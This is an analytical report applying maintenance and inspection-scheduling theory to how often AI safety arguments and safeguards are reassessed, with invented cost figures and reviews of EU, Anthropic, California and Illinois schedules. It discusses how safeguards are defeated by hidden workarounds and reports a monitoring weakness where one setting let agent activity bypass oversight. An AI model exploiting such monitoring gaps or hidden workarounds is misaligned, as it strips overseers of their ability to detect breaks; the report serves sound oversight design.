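The developer could run assessments back to back, but the results would always be out of date. At 14 months, the hazard rate is 5.7 breaks a year. Suppose that each assessment examines the system as it was on the first day and reports a month later. After a break, it would then take about half a month for the next assessment to start and another month for the report to arrive. If the hazard rate stayed at 5.7, the safety argument would contain a false claim 42 percent of the time. Extra teams could start a new assessment every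 day, but this would reduce the share only to about a third, because each report would still take a month. A single team with a one-week assessment would reduce it to 14 percent. Once the interval between assessments approaches the length of an assessment, it is better to spend money on shorter assessments, for example by reassessing only the claims in doubt, than on more of them.

A developer also needs time to expand its assessment staff. In the invented example, Keller's density rises from 3.5 assessments a year to 10 after one year and 28 after two. Viscolani's model of random checks limits how fast the checking rate can rise. In one of his cases, the hazard rate grows with the square of time, and the checking rate cannot rise fast enough to keep pace. The best policy is then to start adding checks before the current rate becomes too low, because the inspector cannot catch up later. By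 the same logic, a developer who expects the hazard rate to climb should train assessors while the existing schedule still looks adequate.

Later still, the formula's result reverses, and the cheapest policy is never to assess. With a constant hazard rate λ, checking saves money only if an assessment costs less than L/λ. In the invented example, the reversal comes after about 27 months, when the hazard rate reaches 50 a year. The average claim then lasts 7.3 days after each repair, and keeping it true for that long is worth $400,000, the price of one assessment. Keller's density does not show the reversal because it assumes frequent checks, and it would give 35 assessments a year. Neither answer is acceptable for a system that could do serious harm. If a claim cannot stay true for longer than a week, the developer should restrict or withdraw the system until the claim is more robust.

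### Is growth in capability a hazard rate?

A hazard rate that doubles every few months may seem natural for AI, because several organisations track how fast AI models are improving. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how well models carry out cyberattack tasks.

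Such measures can give different rates of growth without any of them being wrong. Suppose the longest task a model completes in half of its attempts grows eightfold in a year, while the longest task it completes in four out of five attempts grows only fourfold. The first measure doubles every four months and the second every six. An index that adds points has no doubling time, because its zero is arbitrary. Scores on a cyber test may rise faster than a general index if developers train their models heavily on programming, or they may stop rising because the models have solved every task.

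The bigger difficulty is that none of these measures is expressed in breaks per year, as a hazard rate is. To convert them, a developer has to know how much capability would make a claim false. Suppose a claim will fail once AI tools can complete tasks of some critical length, and the developer thinks this length is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next ten doublings. If the tools' time horizon doubles every four months, the claim will break within 40 months and is equally likely to break in any of them. The hazard rate starts at 1 in 40 a month, or 0.30 a year. After a year, if the claim still holds, the rate is 1 in 28 a month, or 0.43 a year. In this invented example, capability has grown eightfold but the hazard rate has risen by only 43 percent, so the best interval shortens by only 16 percent.

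The same growth can also produce a much higher hazard rate. If the developer knew that the critical length was within the next doubling, the rate would start at 1 in 4 a month, or 3 a year, and climb steeply. Growth measures are therefore more useful for judging how close a system is to a known limit, as with Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, than for setting the reassessment interval directly.

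The measures compare successive models, but a deployed model's hazard rate can change even if the model does not, because the rate depends on how many people try to get around the safeguards and how often they succeed. In an invented case, a model faces 1,000 serious attempts a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding a lasting way around the safeguards. This gives the running example's 0.5 breaks a year. If wider use triples the number of attempts, and new tools and better prompting double the chance of success, the unchanged model's hazard rate rises sixfold to 3 a year and the best interval falls from 3.4 months to 1.4.

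If the developer then adds a filter that stops 90 percent of otherwise successful attempts, the hazard rate falls to 0.3 and the best interval grows to 4.4 months. A newer, more capable model with good safeguards can need reassessment less often than an old one with poor safeguards. The doubling every four months in the running example is best read as a stress test of the schedule, since nobody has measured how fast the hazard rate of any AI safety argument is growing.

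### Assumptions that fail for AI

Maintenance models usually assume that wear only increases. *Risk or Replace* (2026), a recent study of condition-based maintenance with unknown parameters, assumes that damage never shrinks and always grows by the same random law. Viscolani likewise lets the checking rate rise but never fall. A new safeguard, however, can make an AI system safer than it was at approval. Suppose, using invented figures, that it cuts the hazard rate in the running example from 4 breaks a year to 0.4. The best interval lengthens from 1.2 months to 3.8, and a developer who kept to 1.2 months would pay 74 percent more than necessary. In any such case, a schedule that can only tighten would waste assessors' time and give developers no credit for improving their safeguards.

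The maintenance models also rely on many similar units that fail independently. The hospital in Wang's study had 105 similar pumps, and a leak in one did not cause a leak in another. Copies of an AI model are far more alike than pumps, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat every copy's on the same day. A thousand copies therefore provide little more information about the hazard rate than one, but they multiply the loss. If a hundred customers use the same model, and an unnoticed break costs each of them the hypothetical $20 million a year, L rises a hundredfold. One assessment still covers them all, so the best interval falls from 3.4 months to about 10 days.

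Dividing the expected cost of a cycle by its expected length, which Chipoyera calls the cornerstone of all work that minimises cost per unit of time, works only under renewal, meaning that every cycle starts afresh. A new bearing has no wear, so its schedule can start again with a long gap. If an AI developer repairs a broken claim twelve months after approval, the repair does not return the outside world to its state on the day of approval. In the running example, the hazard rate is still 4 a year and the right interval is still 1.2 months, so restarting the schedule would bring back the 3.4-month interval and its extra cost. A repair can also introduce new faults, which is a reason to hold the next assessment sooner than the schedule requires.

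Fitting any of these models requires observing enough failures. Suppose that a developer finds two breaks in the first year, in months 5 and 11, and repairs each at once. The hazard rate might be doubling every four months from 0.5 a year, or it might be a steady 2 a year. These dates are only 1.4 times as likely under the doubling rate as under the steady one, so they are weak evidence for either. Yet a year later the doubling rate would be 32 breaks a year, with a best inspection interval of about two weeks, while the steady rate would still be 2, with a best interval of 1.7 months. With so few breaks, the data cannot determine the interval, so it depends on what the developer assumes about the growth of the hazard rate.

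Waiting for more data does not solve the problem when breaks are rare. To distinguish a rate of 0.5 breaks a year from a rate of 1 a year with odds of 20 to 1, a developer would need about ten breaks on average, or 20 years of data if the true rate is 0.5.

The last assumption is that failures have nothing to do with the inspector. Random inspection dates are worthwhile when people can hide a break before a known date, as in the case of the taxpayer. Inspections can also cause failures. Chipoyera cites models in which tests hasten failure, and a medical comparison in which X-rays of a cancer patient might cause cancer. In AI, the breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during their evaluations. If each assessment in the running example had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage (both figures invented), its effective cost would rise by $100,000 and the best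 interval would lengthen from 3.4 to 3.8 months. Isolating the test system better would usually be wiser than testing less.

### Planning for the worst case

Keller's minimax solution, which keeps the worst expected cost as low as possible, is one way to schedule inspections when the distribution of failure times is unknown. Roeloffs (1963) reports in *Minimax surveillance schedules with partial information* that Derman had found an earlier minimax schedule for an entirely unknown distribution. Chipoyera dates Derman's work to 1961, two years before the model of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan.

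The reasoning is easy to follow in the running example. Suppose that the break can come at any moment in the coming year, and that the schedule has to guard against the worst one. The worst moment is just after an assessment. If the break comes just after assessment k − 1, the developer pays for k assessments and loses a whole gap, at a total cost of

kc + L × (length of gap k).

The highest of these totals is as low as possible when they are all equal, so each gap must be shorter than the one before it by c/L, which is 7.3 days with the invented figures. The best schedule has ten assessments. The first comes after 69 days, the last gap is under four days, and the cost up to the discovery of the break cannot exceed $4.2 million.

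That result applies when a break always comes at the worst moment within a gap. If breaks instead fall halfway through a gap on average, as in Keller's density, the same reasoning gives a gap of 2√(cs/L) when s years of the plan remain. In the example, the gap is 3.4 months at the start of the year and shrinks towards zero at the end. This schedule has about seven assessments and a worst expected cost of $2.8 million.

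In both cases, the gaps shrink because the developer has already paid for more assessments by the time a late break occurs, so the schedule can allow less undetected loss, not because of any evidence that risk is rising. The schedule also depends on the length of the plan, because there is no worst case if a break could come at any time in an endless future. In a year without a break, the ten-assessment plan costs $4.0 million, compared with about $1.4 million for assessments every 3.4 months.

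Later work extended the idea. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (2001) uses Keller's density to derive minimax schedules for checks that can miss failures or take time. *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems* (Beichelt, 1981) covers systems with and without replacement after a failure. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, the inspector has a fixed number of visits and plays against an opponent, so the best policy is randomized.

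A planner who knows something about the failure law can be less pessimistic. Roeloffs assumes that one percentile is known, for example that a claim has a 10 percent chance of failing within three months. *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known* (Kander and Raviv, 1974) also assumes that the failure rate rises with time. Experts could more plausibly estimate one percentile than the whole failure law. But a percentile estimated before a major change in how people use the system may be wrong afterward, and a new safeguard would make the assumption of a rising failure rate false.

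### Learning as the evidence comes in

Engineers can also start with a guess and revise it. *Optimal Replacement Policies for a Ballistic Missile* describes policies that adapt the interval between replacements as information accumulates. *Optimal Scheduling of Replacement and Inspection* covers a failure law with a known form but an unknown rate.

In the simplest Bayesian version, the planner treats the initial guess as if it came from earlier observations. In the running example, the invented rate of 0.5 breaks a year might count as one break in two years. If the developer then finds two breaks in the first year, the total is three breaks in three years, so the new estimate is 1 break a year and the interval falls from 3.4 to 2.4 months.

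If the hazard rate has been doubling every four months, however, the developer should expect about two breaks in that year, and the true rate at the end of it is 4 breaks a year. The updated interval is twice as long as it should be, because the calculation gives the quiet early months the same weight as the recent ones. The developer could use only the last four months of evidence, but even at the higher rate there would be a 38 percent chance of no break in that period, and the estimate would then be far too low. With so few breaks, no choice of period gives an estimate that is both current and stable.

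Recent studies show that a planner can learn a near-optimal replacement schedule when the law governing failures is unknown but fixed. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) measures regret, a planner's extra cost compared with someone who knew the best replacement interval from the start. The best achievable regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the extra cost per cycle shrinks towards zero. *Risk or Replace* proves that the extra cost of its policy also vanishes, provided that components last much longer than the time between measurements. If the best interval keeps changing, however, a developer who has learned last year's interval perfectly can still be using the wrong one.

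### Planning for a year at a time

A planner who cannot forecast the hazard rate for a decade may be able to forecast it for a year. Over a year, the exact pattern of assessment dates has little effect on cost. In the running example with the hazard rate doubling every four months, Keller's schedule costs $4.97 million over the first year. Six or seven equally spaced assessments, about 1.9 months apart, cost $5.19 million, which is 4 percent more. Shortening the gaps in full proportion to the hazard rate, so that a break is equally likely in each of them, also costs $5.19 million. Keeping to 3.4 months costs $6.17 million, 24 percent more than Keller's schedule. A developer who gets the average rate for the year roughly right can therefore space assessments evenly.

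Chipoyera similarly found that spacing equipment inspections evenly over a limited period may reduce profit only slightly when failures follow a Weibull law, a family that includes both constant and rising hazard rates. Even spacing compares less well over longer periods. In the invented example, it would cost 16 percent more than Keller's schedule over two years.

Short plans weaken the case for long-run averages. *A modelling procedure to optimize component safety inspection over a finite time horizon* compares exact and long-run formulas for a limited period and suggests the long-run one because the exact mathematics is intractable. That may be a fair compromise for a component that will fail and be repaired many times. An AI model that its developer replaces after a year may have one break or none, so its actual cost will probably be far from the average. A yearly plan also depends on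 a new forecast each year, and if the hazard rate jumped in February, the schedule would be wrong until December unless an event trigger reopened it.

### Limiting exposure until the next check

The remaining option is to cap the chance of a break before the next assessment. *Joint Optimization of Opportunistic Predictive Maintenance and Multi-location Spare Part Inventories* (2018) does this for equipment. At each decision, the method predicts the machine's remaining life from its current wear and schedules the next inspection early enough to keep the probability of failure before that inspection below a limit Q. It can then postpone the inspection until spare parts are available, which may raise the probability above Q.

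A rising hazard rate shortens the interval more under a cap than under the cost formula, because under a cap the interval is inversely proportional to the hazard rate rather than to its square root. With the invented figures and a 5 percent cap, the first interval is 34 days, slightly shorter than the 37 days for a constant rate because the hazard rate climbs during the interval. A year later the interval is under five days. If an assessment takes a month, then after only three weeks the developer can no longer meet the cap by scheduling.

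But the developer can keep the interval fixed and limit exposure instead. To keep the chance of a break within one month below 5 percent, the hazard rate can average at most 0.62 a year over that month. After a year of doubling every four months, the rate would average about 4.4. If the hazard rate is proportional to the number of serious attempts, the developer would have to cut those attempts to 14 percent of their unrestricted level, for example by offering the riskiest functions only to verified customers. Four months later, the figure would be 7 percent. A developer who uses up the allowance before the next assessment could suspend those functions until the results are in.

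This approach requires less forecasting than the others because the developer has to estimate the hazard rate only until the next assessment. But the tighter the limit, the more use is lost, and much of that loss falls on users with legitimate needs. The approach also fails when the hazard does not depend on how much people use the system. If a newly published attack method makes a claim false, the claim is false however few customers the system has. Restrictions on access also come too late for a model whose files anyone can already download.

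## What do current AI reassessment schedules imply about cost and risk?

Developers and regulators have had to choose reassessment intervals even though nobody has measured the hazard rate of an AI safety argument. Most of their schedules combine dates with event triggers. The square-root rule can be used in reverse to work out what each interval implies about cost and risk.

### Light and full assessments in the EU

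The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way to meet these duties and includes both a light and a full form of assessment.

In the light form, a developer runs evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and must justify (Measure 1.2). A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in who can use the model and with what tools. For example, a developer might test every month or after each doubling of compute. Depending on the results, monitoring after release and any serious incidents, the developer widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

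In a full assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still hold. The developer must complete this process before release and repeat it under the conditions set in Measure 7.6. For example, it must reassess a model if it has reason to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds, perhaps because the model's abilities or uses have changed or because a similar model was involved in a serious incident. Measure 7.6 also requires the developer to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months to the AI Office, the EU body that receives these reports.

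The event triggers are stronger than most. Before release, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and must update the report if one occurs. In the earlier scaffolding example, the developer could have listed better scaffolding as one of these conditions. If a deliberate change to a released model requires an update, the developer must finish the full assessment before the change reaches the market. A break caused by that change then does no harm to customers if the assessment finds it.

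The six-month date is weaker than it looks, because a developer can skip the update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model within a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an approved reference model.

The exemption for unchanged models is hard to justify when failures can be hidden. If an outsider finds a way to defeat the safeguards and keeps it secret, the model has not changed and the developer has no reason to suspect a problem, so neither the date trigger nor the event trigger requires a full assessment. Only the light evaluations and the monitoring could then detect the failure.

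### Anthropic's changing intervals

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. About once a year, a third party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures.

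Since July 2026, a Risk Report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. For outside readers, this lag adds to undetected time whatever the interval between reports, as the reporting delay does in the Medicare case. If reports are six months apart, a break on the day after one report's cut-off may not become public for seven months. The reports also still rely largely on self-reporting, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Even a three-month interval does little for outside readers if the company misses a break or leaves it out of the report.

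Anthropic's earlier schedule, which took effect in October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic illustrates a year's progress with a threefold increase in each, which makes effective compute grow ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. At twice that pace, or 81-fold a year, it takes 3.8 months, so the compute limit would come first.

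Effective compute is a usage clock, because it measures what went into a model. A condition-based trigger, such as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, measures what the model can do. Two models with the same effective compute can differ in how well they carry out a cyberattack if one was trained mostly on programming. The usage clock is still useful because compute is easy to record and doesn't require a specially designed test.

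Before October 2024, Anthropic's time limit between evaluations was three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late, and that the delay let staff improve their methods for drawing out the model's full abilities. The company extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. If three months was the lowest-cost interval, the square-root rule implies that extending it by three days adds less than 0.1 percent to the yearly cost, while doubling it adds 25 percent.

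A longer interval can still reduce undetected time if it lets assessments find more breaks. Suppose, with invented figures, that the same staff can either find 90 percent of breaks every six months or rush and find 50 percent every three months. If misses are independent, the mean undetected time is 3.7 months on the six-month schedule and 4.5 months on the three-month one. The three-month schedule would do better only if it found more than 58 percent of breaks. Anthropic gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot check whether the change reduced undetected time or only saved work. Anthropic could also have kept the three-month limit and hired more evaluators.

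### What an interval reveals

The square-root rule gives the best interval from the cost of an assessment (c), the break rate (λ) and the yearly loss from an unnoticed break (L). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

c/(λL) = T²/2.

An interval of T years is therefore the cheapest only if c/(λL), the ratio of the cost of an assessment to the risk, equals T²/2. This ratio is 1/2 for a yearly schedule and 1/32 for a quarterly one, so a quarterly schedule suits a system whose risk, relative to the cost of an assessment, is 16 times that of a system suited to a yearly schedule.

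The table applies this to several schedules. Two come from American laws that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. Illinois' SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit of compliance. The last column uses the running example's invented figures of $400,000 per assessment and 0.5 breaks a year.

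| Schedule | Interval | λL/c at which it is cheapest | Implied yearly loss from an unnoticed break |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's summaries | 3 months | 32 | $25.6 million |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | 8 to 32 | $6.4 to $25.6 million |
| EU report updates | 6 months at most | 8 or more | $6.4 million or more |
| Illinois audits, Anthropic's compliance reviews | 12 months | 2 | $1.6 million |

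The approximation is less accurate for long intervals. The exact formula for yearly cost implies a loss of $2.2 million for the yearly schedule and $27.8 million for the quarterly one, a ratio of about 13 instead of 16.

These figures are not estimates of anyone's beliefs. A summary for the state probably costs far less than a full assessment, which would lower the implied loss in the first row. The interval also gives only a ratio, so a regulator that prefers quarterly to yearly checks may think that breaks are more frequent or more harmful, or that checks are cheap.

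Cost changes slowly near the optimum, so even the ratio is uncertain. If the best interval for the running example were six months, quarterly and yearly schedules would each have a total cost of $2.0 million a year, 25 percent above the minimum. An organisation with the same beliefs could reasonably choose either. The quarterly schedule would involve $1.6 million for assessments and $0.4 million in harm, and the yearly schedule would reverse those amounts.

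A developer may reassess too rarely when it pays for the assessments and other people suffer most of the harm. If it counts only a quarter of the loss, it will choose an interval twice as long as the best one for society. If it counts only a sixteenth, it will assess once a year when every three months would be best. A long interval may therefore mean that the developer bears little of the loss rather than that it expects the loss to be small.

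Outsiders would need c, λ and L to tell these explanations apart, but none of the organisations in the table appears to have published them alongside its schedule. The nearest thing to a published cost is the reviewers' pay in Zhang and Esposito's study, but their evaluation was much narrower than a safety assessment. The AI Office may learn more than the public, because the European Commission's Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk. One format the Code suggests is a range of percentages set against a range of damages in euros, but it also allows words such as "moderate", which cannot go into the formula. If developers reported the cost of each assessment and the date of each break they found, the AI Office could begin to check whether six months is reasonable.

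### Screening first, then a full assessment

The Code's light evaluations can serve as the first stage of a two-stage inspection, in which the developer runs a cheap screen often and a full assessment only when the screen raises an alarm.

Suppose the developer in the running example runs a $10,000 screen every two weeks. The screen finds an existing break 80 percent of the time, with independent misses, and raises a false alarm 2 percent of the time (these figures are also invented). Each alarm leads to a $400,000 full assessment, which finds any break at once. The developer then spends $0.26 million a year on screens, $0.21 million on false alarms and $0.20 million on assessments after real breaks. A break goes unnoticed for about ten days on average, which costs another $0.28 million a year. The total is $0.95 million, about a third of the cost of the best schedule of full assessments.

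False alarms can cancel this saving. If 20 percent of screening runs raised a false alarm, the alarms would cost about $2 million a year, and fortnightly screening would be no cheaper than full assessments alone. The developer could recover part of the saving by screening about every 40 days.

Missed breaks do more damage if the screen always misses the same kinds. If it can never detect 30 percent of breaks, each of those lasts nearly two years on average, until a false alarm happens to prompt a full assessment. The table gives the exact yearly costs in millions of dollars, based on the invented inputs.

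| Policy | Screen can find every break | Screen never finds 30% of breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment every 3.4 months, no screen | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Screen every two weeks, full assessment only after an alarm | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| The same, plus a full assessment every six months | 1.75 | 2.25 |

Screening alone becomes more expensive than full assessments alone once the screen cannot detect about one break in nine. Adding a scheduled full assessment limits how long such a break can last. Having one matters much more than its exact date, since even one a year would reduce the $5.14 million cost to $2.37 million.

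The Code's six-monthly update provides this protection, but the Code's exemption for unchanged models removes it. A developer that used the exemption could be in the middle row of the table without knowing which column applied. Measure 1.1 requires the developer to justify the timing of its screening, but a regulator would also need to know what share of breaks the screen misses. The developer could estimate that share by planting known faults.

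### Evaluators who stay

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies continuously, with access like that of senior employees. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and investigate serious incidents or major changes as they happen. Where this is not yet possible, the paper recommends periodic reviews, with extra ones after such events. The main reason it gives for continuous evaluation is that developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Evaluators who stay also don't have to prepare again for each visit, and they can check whether fixes work.

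In the inspection models, continuous presence replaces the price of each assessment with a yearly cost for an embedded team. The best fixed schedule in the running example costs $2.83 million a year, including harm. If the team noticed breaks after two weeks on average, the remaining harm would cost $0.38 million a year, so the team would be worth having for less than about $2.4 million a year. If breaks came once in 20 years instead of once in two, that limit would fall to about $0.86 million a year. All these figures are invented. The paper similarly concedes that continuous assessment may be hard to justify where systems change slowly, but it expects such cases to be uncommon.

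Two cases give some evidence of how much work a visit takes. In March 2026, one evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses, including a single setting that could be changed to make agent activity bypass the monitoring. A later investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research was planned for two days on site but took six. If a three-week visit cost $20,000 in all and could find every break, the square-root rule would give an interval of 23 days with the other invented figures unchanged. That is barely longer than the visit itself, so it would be just as reasonable to keep the evaluator on site continuously. However, the Anthropic visit covered only part of one safeguard, and a full safety assessment would take many more people.

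Preparation costs also affect the comparison. If half of the $400,000 in the running example went on contracts, vetting and learning the developer's systems, a returning team that avoided those costs could assess every 2.4 months instead of every 3.4. The yearly total would fall from $2.83 million to $2.0 million, even without a permanent presence.

Quarterly publication differs from quarterly inspection. An embedded team can tell the developer about a break on the day it finds it, so the publication date affects how long the break goes undetected by the public but not by the developer. The quarterly interval seems to rest partly on convention, since the paper notes that it matches California's default schedule and offers no calculation of cost or risk.

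A permanent team may become less effective as its members get to know the staff they are assessing. Frequent checks would soon correct occasional mistakes, but not an assumption that the whole team has stopped questioning. The paper suggests that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings. Rotating the evaluators would also help, although each newcomer needs time to learn the systems.

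The larger obstacle is the supply of evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, and staff they send to one developer may have to stop testing new models elsewhere. When assessments are scarce, each system should receive a share in proportion to the square root of its risk, λL. Suppose evaluators can carry out ten equally expensive assessments a year on two systems, one with a λL of $16 million and the other $1 million (invented figures). The riskier system should get eight and the other two, which leaves an expected loss of $1.25 million a year, compared with $1.7 million if each gets five. Assessing every system at the same interval would therefore waste scarce expertise. The Code avoids some of this waste by applying its six-month date only to each developer's most capable models.

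Regulators also need staff to read the reports. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the law's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They supported enlarging the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. If reports arrive faster than staff can examine them, shortening the reassessment interval will add paperwork without finding more breaks.

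### Yearly reviews of compliance

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider a narrower check, in which an outsider examines whether a company follows its own safety policy. A company can pass this review even if the policy is inadequate. They compare reviews at the company's convenience, on fixed dates and after events such as a planned release. Their least demanding option lets the company choose when to hold the review, while both of the more demanding options are yearly because they think the benefits of more frequent reviews may not justify the cost.

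A yearly review can be reasonable here even if three months is the right interval for a safety assessment, because a lapse in procedure does not always make a system dangerous. If a review costs $400,000 and the company breaks an important rule once in two years (both figures are invented), yearly reviews are cheapest under the exact formula when each year of an undetected lapse costs $2.2 million. But if the rule is that staff must check serious flags within an hour, a lapse could leave the system without one of its main safeguards, and the six months that yearly reviews would take to find it, on average, would be a long time.

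The costs that Homewood and colleagues list include reviewers' fees, managers' attention, employees' time in interviews and lawyers' work on disclosure. Too many reviews could also tire the staff and lower the quality of each review. Anthropic described the same trade-off when it gave up its three-month limit. A company could ease this trade-off by using its own reviewers as a screen. Homewood and colleagues suggest that internal reviews could take place more often than external ones and find problems before the external reviewers arrive. Internal reviews will miss problems if employees keep quiet for fear of retaliation, so they could not replace the yearly review.

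Staff may also follow the rules only around a fixed review date. Besides random dates, Homewood and colleagues point to holding the review just before a release, so that staff are most careful when mistakes could do the most damage. A company that expects a review to delay its release will probably resist this. Reviewing before every release would also leave long gaps at a company that rarely releases models, and would mean twelve reviews a year at one that releases them monthly. A yearly review, plus one before each major release, would limit both the gaps and the workload.
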